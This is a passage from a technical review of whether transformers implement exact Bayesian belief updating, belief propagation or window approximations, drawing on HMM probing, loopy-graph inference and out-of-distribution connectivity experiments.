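| Fitted to interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The most accurate probe is therefore useless for changing the network's predictions. The reason lies in the weight that regression gives to each principal direction of the activations:

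$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance along the direction}+\lambda/n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. If the activations barely vary along a direction, even a tiny covariance produces a very large weight. In the mess3 network, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounts for 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight, and the output doesn't depend on that direction.

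Testing on held-out sequences doesn't reveal the problem, because the ordinary probe is still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on them. This also matters for all the probing results on trees and grammars. Good accuracy on new inputs shows that the information is reliably present, but the directions the probe uses may have no effect on the network's prediction.

The ridge result is more encouraging for the belief account, since shifting the belief along these directions changes the output mostly as the HMM implies. But the intervention comes after the last layer, where only the output step remains, and in mess3 each belief corresponds to exactly one prediction. Changing the "belief" there may therefore just be changing the prediction. The triangle the ridge probe recovers is also visibly distorted, perhaps because the final vector determines log-probabilities, which are a nonlinear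 function of the belief.

In the forward algorithm, changing a belief also changes every later belief. Changing a transformer's final vector at one position can't have this effect, because later positions read only from earlier layers. A test of recursive updating would have to change a belief in a lower layer and check whether later positions change as they would in the forward algorithm.

### How attention changes the update

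A one-layer network can't run the forward algorithm, because attention gives each position access to the earlier symbols but not to beliefs computed from them. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what such a network could do instead and tests the predictions on one-layer networks trained on versions of mess3.

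Their proposal is that attention treats each symbol as separate evidence about the current state and adds up the corrections. Let $\pi$ be the belief before any symbols, which is 1/3 for each state, and let $c(o)$ be the change in belief that a single current symbol $o$ would cause. If the process moves to each other state with probability $x$, the constrained belief is

$$r_t=\pi+\sum_{n=0}^{t-1}(1-3x)^n\,c(o_{t-n}).$$

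The factor $(1-3x)^n$ accounts for the chance that the state has changed in the $n$ steps since the symbol appeared. Attention can compute this form because the attention weights supply the factor and the value vectors supply the corrections.

With $x=0.15$ and a probability of 0.6 that a state emits its own symbol, a single A raises the belief in state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. An A one step earlier gives a correction of $0.55\times0.267=0.147$. The constrained and exact beliefs compare as follows.

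| Symbols, oldest first | Constrained belief in state A | Exact belief in state A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| A, B | 0.347 | 0.316 |
| Many As in a row | 0.926 | 0.818 |

Adding corrections works reasonably well here, but with the more informative symbols used by Shai and colleagues, two As would give a belief of 1.29, which is too large to be a probability. The feed-forward layer therefore has to transform the constrained beliefs into the exact ones.

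Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns in their networks. After attention, the vectors form a fractal that resembles the constrained beliefs, and after the feed-forward layer they form the fractal of exact beliefs. Attention falls off with distance approximately as $(1-3x)^n$ and depends little on which symbols occur. The value vectors for the three symbols point to the corners of a triangle. The theory also predicts the symbol embeddings, except those at the first two positions, whose sign is the opposite of the prediction.

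The best evidence comes from a case where the theory predicts that a single attention head will fail. The more general claim that transformers represent beliefs does not predict this failure. When $x$ is greater than 1/3, $1-3x$ is negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign. At $x=0.5$, the process never stays in the same state, so an A one step ago is evidence against state A and an A two steps ago is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head is not enough. Networks with one head performed worse and recovered the wrong geometry, and a second head with value vectors pointing the opposite way solved the problem.

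The theory fits closely when a state emits its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the deviations grow outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues do not give a formula for what the feed-forward layer does. Any such layer is also limited in what it could do, because different histories can have the same sum of corrections. For example, when $x=0.127$, $1-3x$ is about 0.618, and the sequences AAB and BBA have the same sum because $0.618+0.618^2=1$. But if each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.85, the exact belief in state A is 0.29 after AAB and 0.65 after BBA.

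The feed-forward layer could still separate these two sequences if the vector also stored the latest symbol. Adding a C to the end of both makes their latest symbols the same. The exact beliefs in state A are then 0.11 and 0.20, but a network that strictly followed the constrained update would have to treat the two sequences alike. Pairs like this would make a useful test without changing the training distribution.

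For random-random-XOR, the constrained update fails completely. A single earlier bit carries no information about the current state without the bits around it, so every correction except the one for the current bit is zero. The network must combine bits in some other way, which presumably takes several layers, and this may be related to the belief being spread across layers. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

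### More training does not lead to the exact belief

If a network can only approximate the exact belief, longer training should eventually stop improving the approximation. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, tested this on mess3 with the kind of four-layer network that Shai and colleagues used. He trained sixteen networks for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the original experiment. Both the excess prediction loss and the error of a belief probe fell steadily, roughly as power laws.

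One network continued to 100 million steps. Its probe error stopped falling, rose again and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network approaches a representation close to the exact beliefs but not identical to them. If $\delta$ is the gap between the two and the squared distance to the network's own target shrinks as $An^{-E}$ after $n$ steps, the squared error relative to the exact beliefs is

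$$An^{-E}-2\,(\gamma_n-\alpha)\cdot\delta+\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma_n$ is the current representation and $\alpha$ is its target. At first the shrinking term dominates. The network may then pass close to the exact beliefs on the way to its target, which produces a dip, and the error finally settles at $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$.

Farrugia-Roberts devised this model after the error had started to rise but before it levelled off, so the model predicted the levelling off. However, a simple version of the model doesn't match the measured curve, and only one network was trained for this long. The result is consistent with an update constrained by the architecture, but it doesn't show what that update is.

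### A window of recent symbols

Dai and colleagues describe a one-layer network differently. They trained it on 4,000 sequences of 2,049 symbols from a single HMM with three states and three symbols. It has one attention head, 64-entry vectors and 256 hidden units in its feed-forward layer, the same dimensions as the networks of Piotrowski and colleagues.

The candidate algorithms use only the last $n$ symbols. A linear window predictor gives each symbol a score at each position in the window and adds the scores. A table predictor stores a separate prediction for every sequence of $n$ symbols. With three symbols and $n=8$, the linear predictor has 24 inputs and the table has 6,561 entries.

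Attention in the trained network falls mostly on the last six symbols. To see what the network does with them, Dai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the vectors after attention to the symbols in the window and combined it with the best linear predictor for that window. For $n=8$, the combined map was almost identical to the network's own map from these vectors to its output scores. The difference between the two maps shrinks as the window grows and levels off at about six symbols.

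The network's final predictions match the table predictor better than the linear one, whose cosine similarity with the network's output scores falls to about 0.97 for longer windows. After attention, the linear features match better, with a similarity of up to 0.95, compared with only about 0.76 for the table's. Dai and colleagues conclude that attention adds up contributions from recent symbols, and the feed-forward layer turns the sum into the nonlinear prediction.

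The match with the table predictor is weak evidence for a window. Dai and colleagues averaged the network's output scores over all positions with the same last $n$ symbols before comparing them with the table. This averaging makes an accurate predictor roughly match the table whatever $n$ is, even if the predictor uses the entire history. The similarity is close to 1 at every window length they tried. The attention pattern is better evidence that old symbols have little influence.

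### Where the accounts agree and where they differ

For one-layer networks, the belief account and the window account describe nearly the same computation. In both, attention sums a contribution from each recent symbol, and the feed-forward layer transforms the sum nonlinearly into an accurate prediction. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the sum as an approximate belief, and Dai and colleagues as a set of linear features. The constrained update is a linear window predictor whose weights shrink gradually for older symbols instead of cutting off at a fixed distance.

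The accounts differ on what determines how quickly the weights fade. In the constrained update, the rate depends only on the transition probabilities, but Dai and colleagues found that the attention window also grows when the symbols become noisier and the transition entropy is held fixed. In their three-state HMM, the influence of the current state shrinks by only about 10% per step. Weights that faded at that rate would put slightly less than half of their total on the last six symbols, but the network puts most of its attention there.

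The difference may come from sequence length. The constrained update counts old evidence as if no newer symbols had replaced it. This causes little error over ten symbols, but the errors could become large over thousands, and a faster decay would then improve the predictions. Training the same small network on mess3 with both short and long sequences would test this explanation.

Dai and colleagues also found that the attention window grew as the transitions became more random, which is hard to interpret. In their appendix, they attribute this to the chain mixing more slowly, so that its starting state matters for longer. But under the definitions in their main text, more random transitions make the chain mix faster. The constrained update would then predict a shorter window, so either the description is wrong or neither account explains the result.

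### Why a short window can be nearly optimal

Fast mixing is one reason a window can work. In the random five-state HMMs, for example, the influence of an old state roughly halves at each step. But the HMM in Dai and colleagues' small experiment mixes slowly, so the short window there needs a different explanation.

Informative symbols also reduce the effect of an observer's initial belief. Consider an HMM with roughly the same entropies as theirs, in which a state persists with probability 0.94 and emits its own symbol with probability 0.7. Suppose one observer is certain the state is A, another is certain it is B, and both then see A, A, C, A, A, B, A, A. They end up assigning state A probabilities of 0.972 and 0.961, a difference of about 0.01. Mixing alone would have left a difference of 0.47.

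Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, prove a general version of this. They define observability as a number $\gamma$ such that two beliefs about the state always lead to symbol distributions at least $\gamma$ times as far apart. A window can then approximate the prediction from the full history to within an average error $\epsilon$ if its length is of order

$$\gamma^{-4}\log(d/\epsilon),$$

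where $d$ measures the complexity of the transitions. The logarithm means that high accuracy costs relatively few extra symbols. The cost of uninformative symbols is much greater. In mess3, $\gamma$ is 0.775 and $\gamma^{-4}$ is about 3, but for $\gamma=0.1$ it is 10,000. These figures only show how the bound scales, since it has an unspecified constant and may be far from the true requirement.

Hao and colleagues also probed a 16-layer transformer trained on a mixture of HMMs. Probes identified nearby preceding symbols most accurately in lower layers and more distant ones in higher layers. A deeper network may therefore build its window gradually, although the same pattern would appear if it combined blocks of symbols into longer blocks, as in the construction by Hu and colleagues.

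### A test with uninformative stretches

The window works because new symbols keep providing information about the state, so a good test would cut off that information. One could add a fourth symbol, a blank, that every state emits with probability 0.1. A blank gives no information about the state, so the forward algorithm applies only the transition probabilities at that step. In training, blanks would occur independently, so a run of ten would almost never appear.

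Suppose that each state moves to each of the other two with probability 0.01 and that the non-blank symbols are as informative as in mess3. Two As raise the belief in state A from 1/3 to 0.98, and after ten blanks it is still 0.81. If the next symbol is not a blank, it should therefore be A with probability 0.69. A predictor limited to the last eight symbols has only blanks as input, so it assigns A a probability of 1/3.

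Both predictors could score almost equally well on ordinary sequences. The test sequences need not be longer than the training ones, which avoids the problem with position vectors that complicated the length tests on many HMMs. A network that followed the constrained update would retain the evidence from the two As, but its feed-forward layer might get the strength of that evidence wrong, because it would have learned how to correct the sums on ordinary sequences. Plotting the prediction against the number of blanks would show whether it follows the exact curve, fades too quickly or drops suddenly at a fixed distance.

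Such a test could rule out a short window, but it couldn't show that a network updates a belief one symbol at a time, because a network that multiplied the transition matrices in blocks would give the same answers.

### Pre-trained language models

Language models trained on ordinary text face a harder version of the task, because they must infer the HMM from the sequence they are reading. Dai and colleagues gave 12 such models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences of up to 4,096 symbols from HMMs with four hidden states. They used 75 settings, varying the randomness of the transitions, the randomness of the emissions and the number of symbols.

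The models' predictions generally approach those of the forward algorithm with the true parameters as the sequence gets longer, but the OLMo models get worse beyond about a thousand symbols, and Llama 3.1 8B's performance drops sharply at 4,096. Dai and colleagues excluded one setting because most of the models failed to continue a string of one repeated symbol, a failure they attribute to training on natural language.

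They compared the models with several algorithms that also learn from the sequence. They ruled out Baum–Welch, which repeatedly re-estimates the HMM's tables, because it predicts well from very short sequences and the language models don't. The remaining candidates are linear and table-based window predictors and a spectral method, which uses the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples to construct a recursive belief update. Each of these resembles the language models in some settings but not all.

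Dai and colleagues then examined the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. Their probe uses only the few directions along which the activations vary most (eight in the main intervention tests), so it avoids the low-variance directions that made the ordinary probe misleading on mess3. For the interventions, they ran the model on one sequence and replaced part of its activations at the last position with those from another sequence. They checked whether the most likely next symbol changed to the one implied by the other sequence.

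In an HMM with slow mixing and noisy symbols, the exact belief can already be read from the activations in the first three layers. But replacing those activations has little effect on the prediction, even when the entire vector is replaced. The same replacement in later layers does change the prediction. After an early replacement, later layers can still collect evidence from all the earlier positions, which the intervention left unchanged, and this evidence probably overrides the replaced vector.

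The prediction based on the last symbol alone is also readable in this HMM, but changing it has essentially no effect on the output. In an HMM with fast mixing and clear symbols, where the last symbol is nearly all one needs, changing this last-symbol prediction works almost as well as changing the exact belief. The gap between what is readable and what affects the output is more extreme in OLMo-2-1B, where a probe reads the exact belief accurately but no intervention changes the prediction as expected.

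Of the algorithms that learn from the sequence, the window predictors affected the output most across the two types of HMM. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use finite-window approximations rather than optimal, iterative inference. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because changing the exact belief also steers Qwen3-1.7B successfully in both HMMs. In addition, a good window predictor and the exact belief give similar predictions, so the directions that encode them will overlap.

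The comparison with the spectral method has another weakness, because in the slow-mixing HMM the method still predicts worse than the window predictor after 4,096 symbols. Changing the activations towards its estimate therefore tests a recursive update with poor parameters. A model that updated beliefs recursively with better parameters might not respond to that change either.

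## Graphs with loops, where belief propagation makes errors of its own

BP is exact on trees, so a network that gives perfect outputs in tests on trees could be using any exact method. On graphs with loops, BP usually gives wrong answers, which can be found by running it. A network should make the same errors if it copies BP, but not if it has learned exact inference.

### Why loops cause double counting

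On a tree, BP avoids counting evidence twice because each node's message to a neighbor leaves out what that neighbor sent. But if the graph has a loop, evidence can travel around it and return to the node it came from, where it is counted again as if it were new.

The smallest example is a triangle of three binary variables, A, B and C. Each pair has weight 0.9 for agreement and 0.1 for disagreement. The only evidence is on A, with weight 0.7 for the value 1 and 0.3 for the value 0. Because there is no evidence on B or C, summing the product of the three pair weights over their four combinations gives 0.756 for either value of A. The exact marginal probability that A is 1 is therefore 0.7.

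BP starts with uniform messages. A's evidence passes to B, then to C, and returns to A as a belief of 0.602 in the value 1. The same thing happens in the other direction. BP multiplies both messages by A's own evidence, which gives a belief of 0.843, and this stronger belief then passes around the triangle again.

| Trips round the triangle | BP's belief that A is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.843 |
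| 2 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 0.896 |
| Limit | 0.902 |

The beliefs about B and C settle at 0.883, whereas their exact marginal is 0.690.

*Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops* (Weiss, 1997) explains such results by "unwrapping" the loop. After any number of rounds, BP's belief is the exact answer for a different, loop-free graph that contains copies of the original variables. For example, BP's belief of 0.843 after one trip around the loop is the exact marginal of the middle variable in a seven-variable chain where A appears three times, each time with its own evidence of 0.7.

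Weiss also proves that on a single loop of binary variables, BP correctly identifies the most likely value of each variable, even though its probabilities are wrong. A test that scored only the most likely value would therefore not detect the error.

BP is less predictable on larger graphs. *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013; first published in 1999) compared BP's marginals with the exact ones on four types of network. BP often converged, and when it did, its marginals were good approximations. On a medical network called QMR, however, the beliefs oscillated and had no obvious relationship to the correct ones.

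### What a copy of BP would get wrong

The direction of BP's error depends on the loop. Suppose B and C now prefer to disagree, with weight 0.9 for disagreement, while the other two pairs still prefer to agree. A's evidence then returns to A reversed and partly cancels the original evidence. The exact marginal of A is still 0.7, but BP settles at 0.570.

| Triangle | Exact marginal of A | BP |
|---|---|---|
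| All pairs prefer agreement, weight 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.902 |
| One pair prefers disagreement, weight 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.570 |
| All pairs prefer agreement, weight 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.703 |

If a network were overconfident on the first triangle and underconfident on the second, by about these amounts, its errors would be hard to explain unless it was copying BP, because a network that was simply overconfident would be overconfident on both.

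The third triangle is useless as a test because its factors are so weak that almost no influence travels all the way around the loop. The small graphs in Coppola's loop trials are also poor tests, since BP was nearly exact on them. *On the Convexity and Reliability of the Bethe Free Energy Approximation* (2024) finds that the errors of the approximation behind BP rise steeply once the strength of the factors passes a threshold, most clearly when every factor favors agreement between its two variables. Test graphs should have factors stronger than that threshold.

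The BP oracle also has to run for the right number of rounds. If a transformer performs one round of BP per layer, a two-layer network stops before A's evidence has returned to A, so its belief about A is exactly right, at 0.7. But its belief about B is already wrong, at 0.766, because A's evidence has reached B by both routes. A fair test compares the network with BP after every plausible number of rounds, as well as with BP's limit.

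If the network's answers match the exact marginals instead, this rules out plain BP but not every kind of message passing. Weiss shows that on a single loop, a node can correct its belief using the speed at which its messages converge. For binary variables, let $b$ be BP's final belief and $r$ the factor by which the remaining error in the messages shrinks on each trip, once they are close to their limit. The exact marginal is

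$$\frac{b+r(1-b)}{1+r}.$$

In the first triangle, $b=0.902$ and $r=0.336$, which gives 0.700. A network could in principle run BP and then apply this correction.

A transformer could also run BP with altered factor weights that compensate for some of the double counting. But *What Cannot be Learned with Bethe Approximations* (2012) shows that BP can't reproduce some sets of marginals, even with parameters fitted to them. For certain graphs, these include marginals from models in which all the factors favour agreement.

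Training on samples or exact marginals rewards a network for moving away from BP wherever BP is wrong. On a triangle, exact inference requires adding up only eight products. On large graphs with many loops, no known method is both exact and fast in general, so a network of limited size will have to approximate. Its errors might match BP's or be quite different.

### Graph neural networks

Researchers first studied this kind of learning with graph neural networks, which keep a vector at each node of a graph and update it with learned messages from the node's neighbours. *Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks* (Yoon, Liao and colleagues, 2018) trained such networks on exact marginals. It used 13 graph shapes, from trees to fully connected graphs, each with nine binary variables and 100 random settings of the factors. The input included the factor weights and the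 evidence, so a trained network could run on graphs outside its training set.

Yoon and colleagues first tested the networks on new nine-variable graphs with the training shapes. The networks were accurate on trees, where BP is exact, and their accuracy fell more slowly than BP's as the number of loops increased. They also did better than BP on most loopy graphs among 16-variable versions of the training shapes and random graphs of both sizes. On the 16-variable versions with many loops, their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact marginals was less than a tenth of BP's.

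BP won on the 16-variable graphs with a single loop, probably because evidence has to cross 16 links to get back to its source. With the triangle's factors, BP on a loop of that length would settle at 0.710 instead of 0.902, which leaves little error to correct.

These results fit the prediction that good training leads a network away from BP. They can't show that a network learns message passing on its own, because message passing is built into the architecture. One version has a vector for every BP message and, like BP, leaves out the recipient's own contribution. The other has one vector per variable, but it also exchanges information only along the links of the graph. Training determines what the messages contain and how the nodes combine them.

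*Belief Propagation Neural Networks* (Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) builds in even more of the algorithm, starting from the BP equations and adding a learned adjustment to the messages. In its strictest form, the network can converge only to solutions that BP could also converge to, so on the triangle it would have to give 0.902. Training can help it converge faster or choose a better solution when BP has several.

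The networks mainly estimated the normalising constant $Z$ rather than marginals. After training on 50 grids of 100 variables, the strict network converged on all 50 validation grids, while BP failed on six. On the other 44, the typical error in $\log Z$ was 0.97 for the network and 7.20 for BP. A more flexible version also beat BP on grids with 196 variables and on grids with factors drawn from a different distribution.

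Another of their experiments tests BP's rule against sending a message straight back to its sender. When the researchers removed this rule from one version of their neural network, its validation error in $\log Z$ rose from 5.63 to 8.43 on graphs that describe communities in a social network. The rule is therefore useful even in a network that is free to learn its own messages. Later recurrent networks on factor graphs extended this approach to factors that link three variables. They also beat BP on loopy graphs and generalized to somewhat larger ones.

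### A transformer that removes variables one at a time

Variable elimination is exact on any graph. It removes one variable at a time and replaces the factors that include it with a single new factor over its neighbours. In the triangle, removing C creates a factor between A and B with weight $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$ for agreement and 0.18 for disagreement. Multiplying this by the existing factor between A and B gives 0.738 and 0.018. Removing B then leaves 0.756 for either value of A, so the answer depends only on A's own evidence and is 0.7.

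The difficulty is the size of the new factors. Removing a binary variable with 30 neighbours creates a table with about a billion entries.

*In-Context Graphical Inference* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) trains a transformer to imitate this procedure with compressed tables. At each step, the network removes a variable and predicts the new factor as a product of small matrices, at most $16\times16$. For 30 binary neighbours, the matrices contain at most 15,360 numbers. The attention scores include a term for the distance between two variables in the graph, which the program updates after each removal.

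The training data include grids, trees and random graphs. The published tests cover graphs from a 2022 inference competition, protein models and spin glasses, in which random factors make some pairs of variables more likely to agree and others more likely to disagree. On the competition graphs, training and test examples come from the same families. Training and test examples differ more clearly for the fully connected spin glasses, where training uses up to 200 variables and an interaction strength $\beta$ of up to 1.5, while the out-of-distribution tests go up to 1,000 variables and $\beta=3$.

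The table gives the average error per variable, where a variable's error is the sum of the absolute errors in its probabilities. "Direct attention" is a six-layer network that uses attention between neighbours and predicts all the marginals at once.

| Test graphs | BP | Kuck and colleagues' network | Direct attention | Elimination transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition graphs | 0.077 | 0.041 | 0.150 | 0.020 |
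| Spin glass, 100 variables, $\beta=1$ | 0.065 | 0.021 | 0.125 | 0.011 |
| Spin glass, 500 variables, $\beta=2$ | no convergence | 0.105 | 0.315 | 0.048 |
| Spin glass, 1,000 variables, $\beta=3$ | no convergence | 0.185 | 0.485 | 0.080 |

The elimination transformer is clearly not reproducing BP's answers. But its designers chose elimination for it, so its success is weak evidence about what an ordinary transformer would learn. The direct attention network is a little closer to an ordinary transformer, and it did worse than BP wherever BP converged. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether its errors resemble BP's, and we can't tell just from how far its answers are from the exact ones.

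The spin-glass figures also call for caution. Cheng and colleagues describe the reference marginals for up to 100 variables as exact results from the junction tree algorithm, a relative of variable elimination. On a fully connected graph of 100 binary variables, that algorithm would need a table with $2^{100}$ entries, which no computer can store. The references must have come from another method, perhaps the sampling that the researchers used for larger graphs.

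Also, a third of the fully connected spin glasses have no evidence on any variable. Swapping all the 0s and 1s then leaves the distribution unchanged, so every exact marginal is 0.5. A network can get these marginals right without any inference, and BP gets them right if it starts from uniform messages. Reporting results separately for graphs with and without evidence would make the comparison much more informative.

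### Transformer decoders for error-correcting codes

BP's best-known success on loopy graphs is decoding error-correcting codes. A sender adds redundant bits so that certain groups of bits always contain an even number of 1s. A matrix $H$ lists these parity checks. The code's factor graph, called a Tanner graph, links each check to the bits it covers and usually has many loops. The receiver gets noisy values and must infer which bits the sender transmitted.

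*Lowering the Error Floor of Error Correction Code Transformer* (2025) describes a widely used transformer for this task. The network receives the size of each noisy value and the result of each parity check, and predicts which signs to reverse. Suppose a check covers three bits and the received values are 0.9, −0.2 and 1.1, where a negative sign means 1. The check fails because the number of 1s is odd, and noise most likely flipped the sign of the second value because it is the closest to zero.

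Before the softmax, the network adds a mask derived from $H$ to the attention scores, which steers attention towards entries that the code relates to each other, so the network doesn't have to learn the graph. Later designs build the graph in more explicitly, according to *Scalable Mamba-Based Message-Passing Neural Decoder for Error-Correcting Codes* (2026), whose own decoder replaces attention with message passing along the edges of the Tanner graph.

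A network can use the graph's structure without running BP. *Structured Masked Diffusion for Shared-Codebook Unsourced Random Access Decoding* (2026) includes a decoder that keeps separate vectors for bits and checks and allows attention only between neighbours. The paper states that this decoder "is not belief propagation", because it makes a single pass through learned layers.

*Interplay Between Belief Propagation and Transformer* (Lau, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a decoder that combines principles from BP with a form of attention designed for the interaction between bits and parity checks. The decoder beats earlier transformer decoders, and also beats BP on short and medium-length low-density parity-check codes, whose checks each cover only a few bits.

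A decoder that makes fewer mistakes than BP can't be giving the same answers, so this result again fits the prediction. However, decoding studies usually measure how often the decoded bits are wrong, which doesn't show whether the decoder's probabilities are close to BP's or to the exact ones. Short codes would allow a direct comparison, because a code that carries 16 bits of information has only 65,536 valid messages, few enough to compute every exact marginal by adding up their probabilities.

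### Ordinary transformers on loopy graphs

The closest experiment with an ordinary transformer layer comes from Wiseman and Kim (2019), in *Amortized Bethe Free Energy Minimization for Learning MRFs*. They used square grids of binary variables with random factors and compared the network's marginals with both BP's and the exact ones. The averages over 100 random settings of the factors are:

| Grid | Mean error, BP | Mean error, transformer | Correlation with exact marginals, BP | Correlation with exact marginals, transformer |
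|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.064 | 0.037 | 0.946 | 0.984 |
| 15 × 15 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.942 | 0.981 |

The transformer is more accurate at every size, but it never saw an exact marginal in training. It minimised the Bethe free energy, a function of the proposed marginals $\tau$:

$$F(\tau)=\sum_a\sum_{x_a}\tau_a(x_a)\log\frac{\tau_a(x_a)}{\psi_a(x_a)}-\sum_i(d_i-1)\sum_{x_i}\tau_i(x_i)\log\tau_i(x_i).$$

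Here $x_a$ is the values of the variables that factor $a$ links, and $d_i$ is the number of factors that include variable $i$. BP's fixed points are the stationary points of this function, subject to the constraint that the proposed marginals agree wherever factors share a variable. The triangle has only one such point, so a perfect minimiser would reproduce BP's 0.902.

It is therefore surprising that the transformer came closer than BP to the exact marginals. BP may have failed to converge on some grids or settled at a poor solution. The transformer's minimisation was also imperfect, because training penalised disagreement between marginals without ruling it out, and this may have helped by chance. Wiseman and Kim don't separate these explanations. A smaller error than BP's doesn't prove that a network has learned a different principle.

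The experiment also can't show that the transformer learned a general inference algorithm. The researchers fitted it anew to each grid. Its only input was a learned vector for each variable, and the factor weights appeared only in the function it minimised. It could not respond to a different grid, so it worked more like a numerical optimiser for one problem at a time.

No published experiment appears to have trained an ordinary transformer on many loopy graphs and compared its predictions with both belief propagation (BP) and exact marginals. Such an experiment would take little compute on small graphs. Ten binary variables have 1,024 joint assignments, so exact marginals are easy to compute. The network would receive the factor weights and the evidence as input and train on sampled values, as in the tree experiments. For each test graph, researchers could measure how far the network's predictions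 are from the exact marginals and from BP after different numbers of rounds.

Such an experiment should include graph shapes that are missing from training. *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which networks are given observations of 12 interacting binary variables and have to infer which of the 66 possible links exist. A transformer was the best of five architectures on familiar types of graph, but two convolutional networks did better on new ones. The transformer tended to predict about as many links as the training graphs had. The convolutional networks' lead is partly misleading, because when most pairs have no link, they can score well by predicting few links or none.

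## What out-of-distribution tests can and cannot establish

A test is out of distribution if its inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Examples include a tree grammar without its top-level correlations, a sequence more than twice as long as any in training, and a lattice the network has never seen. These changes test different parts of a network's method, so passing each test rules out different explanations.

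### Five kinds of shift

The mildest kind of out-of-distribution test changes only how probable each input is. The filtered trees of Garnier-Brun and colleagues are an example, because every test sequence could also have appeared in training. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports another test of this kind, which transformers failed badly.

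Longer inputs test whether a method depends on a fixed number of positions or steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer learns to follow links along a chain of 12 nodes, writing out its steps. After training on examples that need at most four steps, it solved every test example, including those that need 11.

Tests with new parameters differ in how far they depart from the training distribution. Agarwal and colleagues used a new HMM for every sequence, but drew them all from that distribution. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) trains a transformer to choose between two statistical hypotheses, then tests it on data in which an irrelevant offset is tripled, putting the offset outside its training range.

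The effect of a new graph shape is harder to isolate. The shape of Parley's test trees did appear in training, though rarely. *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models* uses one test set with unseen lattices at the training temperature and another with familiar lattices at new temperatures, so the cause of a failure on either set is clearer.

Finally, an input may be impossible under the model, like 99.8% of all strings in the tree grammar with six symbols.

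| Kind of shift | Explanations it can rule out | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Changed probabilities, same possible inputs | Lookup of training examples; rules that work only on common inputs | Garnier-Brun and colleagues; Ye and colleagues |
| Longer inputs | Methods tied to a fixed number of positions or steps | Agarwal and colleagues; *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* |
| New parameters | Parameters stored in the weights; approximations that hold only near the training values | Agarwal and colleagues, within the training range; *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, outside it |
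| New graph shapes | Methods that assume familiar shapes | *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models*; Parley, with a rare shape |
| Impossible inputs | None by comparison with BP, which gives no answer | No comparison with BP so far |

### A contrast case: connectivity in graphs

Ye and colleagues trained transformers to decide, for every pair of nodes in a graph, whether a path connects them. The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each of the 190 possible links was present with probability 0.08. On new graphs of this kind, two-layer transformers were almost perfect. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate cliques of ten nodes (groups in which every node links to every other), their score was close to zero. Neither tuning the training settings nor adding layers helped.

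The score counts a graph as solved only if the network gets every pair right. If errors were independent, a network that got 95% of pairs right would solve only about one graph in 17,000. A network can therefore score near zero even when most of its answers are right.

Any set of links can occur in a random graph, so both kinds of test graph could have appeared in training. But only about one random graph in 300 million consists of two such chains, and the probability of two cliques is below $10^{-97}$. Getting these graphs wrong would therefore barely raise a network's training loss.

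The networks had partly learned a shortcut based on degree, the number of links a node has. Nodes in the training graphs have 1.5 links on average, and two nodes with many links usually belong to the same large component, so predicting that they are connected is usually correct. In a graph of two separate cliques, every node has nine links, so the rule wrongly predicts that the 100 pairs of nodes in different cliques are connected. In a graph of two separate chains, the third node of one chain has the same degree as the third node of the other. A rule based on degree must therefore give the same answer for a pair within one chain and the matching pair across the two chains, so one of the answers is wrong.

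Too few layers can't explain the failure. To show this, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its output to the existing vectors instead of adding it. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for every link and a 1 for every node paired with itself, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. The network starts from $h_0=[I,A]$, and each layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attn}(h)=\frac1n\,\mathrm{ReLU}(hWh^\top)\,h,$$

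where $n$ is the number of nodes and $W$ holds the layer's weights. If $W$ is the identity, the first layer outputs $[I+A^2,\;A+A^3]/n$. An entry of $A^3$ counts the three-step walks between two nodes, where a step may also stay in place, so it is positive exactly when the nodes are at most three links apart. The next layer multiplies three matrices of this kind and reaches $A^9$. With $L$ layers, the network can detect any connection up to $3^L$ links long.

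Ye and colleagues also prove that this limit is tight if the weights are non-negative. Every such network with $L$ layers makes a mistake on some graph of diameter $3^L+1$, where the diameter is the longest shortest path between connected nodes. In their experiments, the limit held even without the restriction on weights. Simplified networks with two layers were at least 99% accurate only up to distance 9, and those with three layers only up to distance 27.

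The two chains have diameter 9 and the cliques have diameter 1, so two layers are enough for both. The problem lies in the training data. If the network treats all node labels alike, each weight matrix splits into two parts,

$$W=P\otimes I+Q\otimes J,$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones and $\otimes$ means that each entry of the left matrix multiplies a full copy of the right one. The part with $I$ joins short paths into longer ones. The part with $J$ ignores the links between particular nodes and passes on totals, from which the network gets the degrees.

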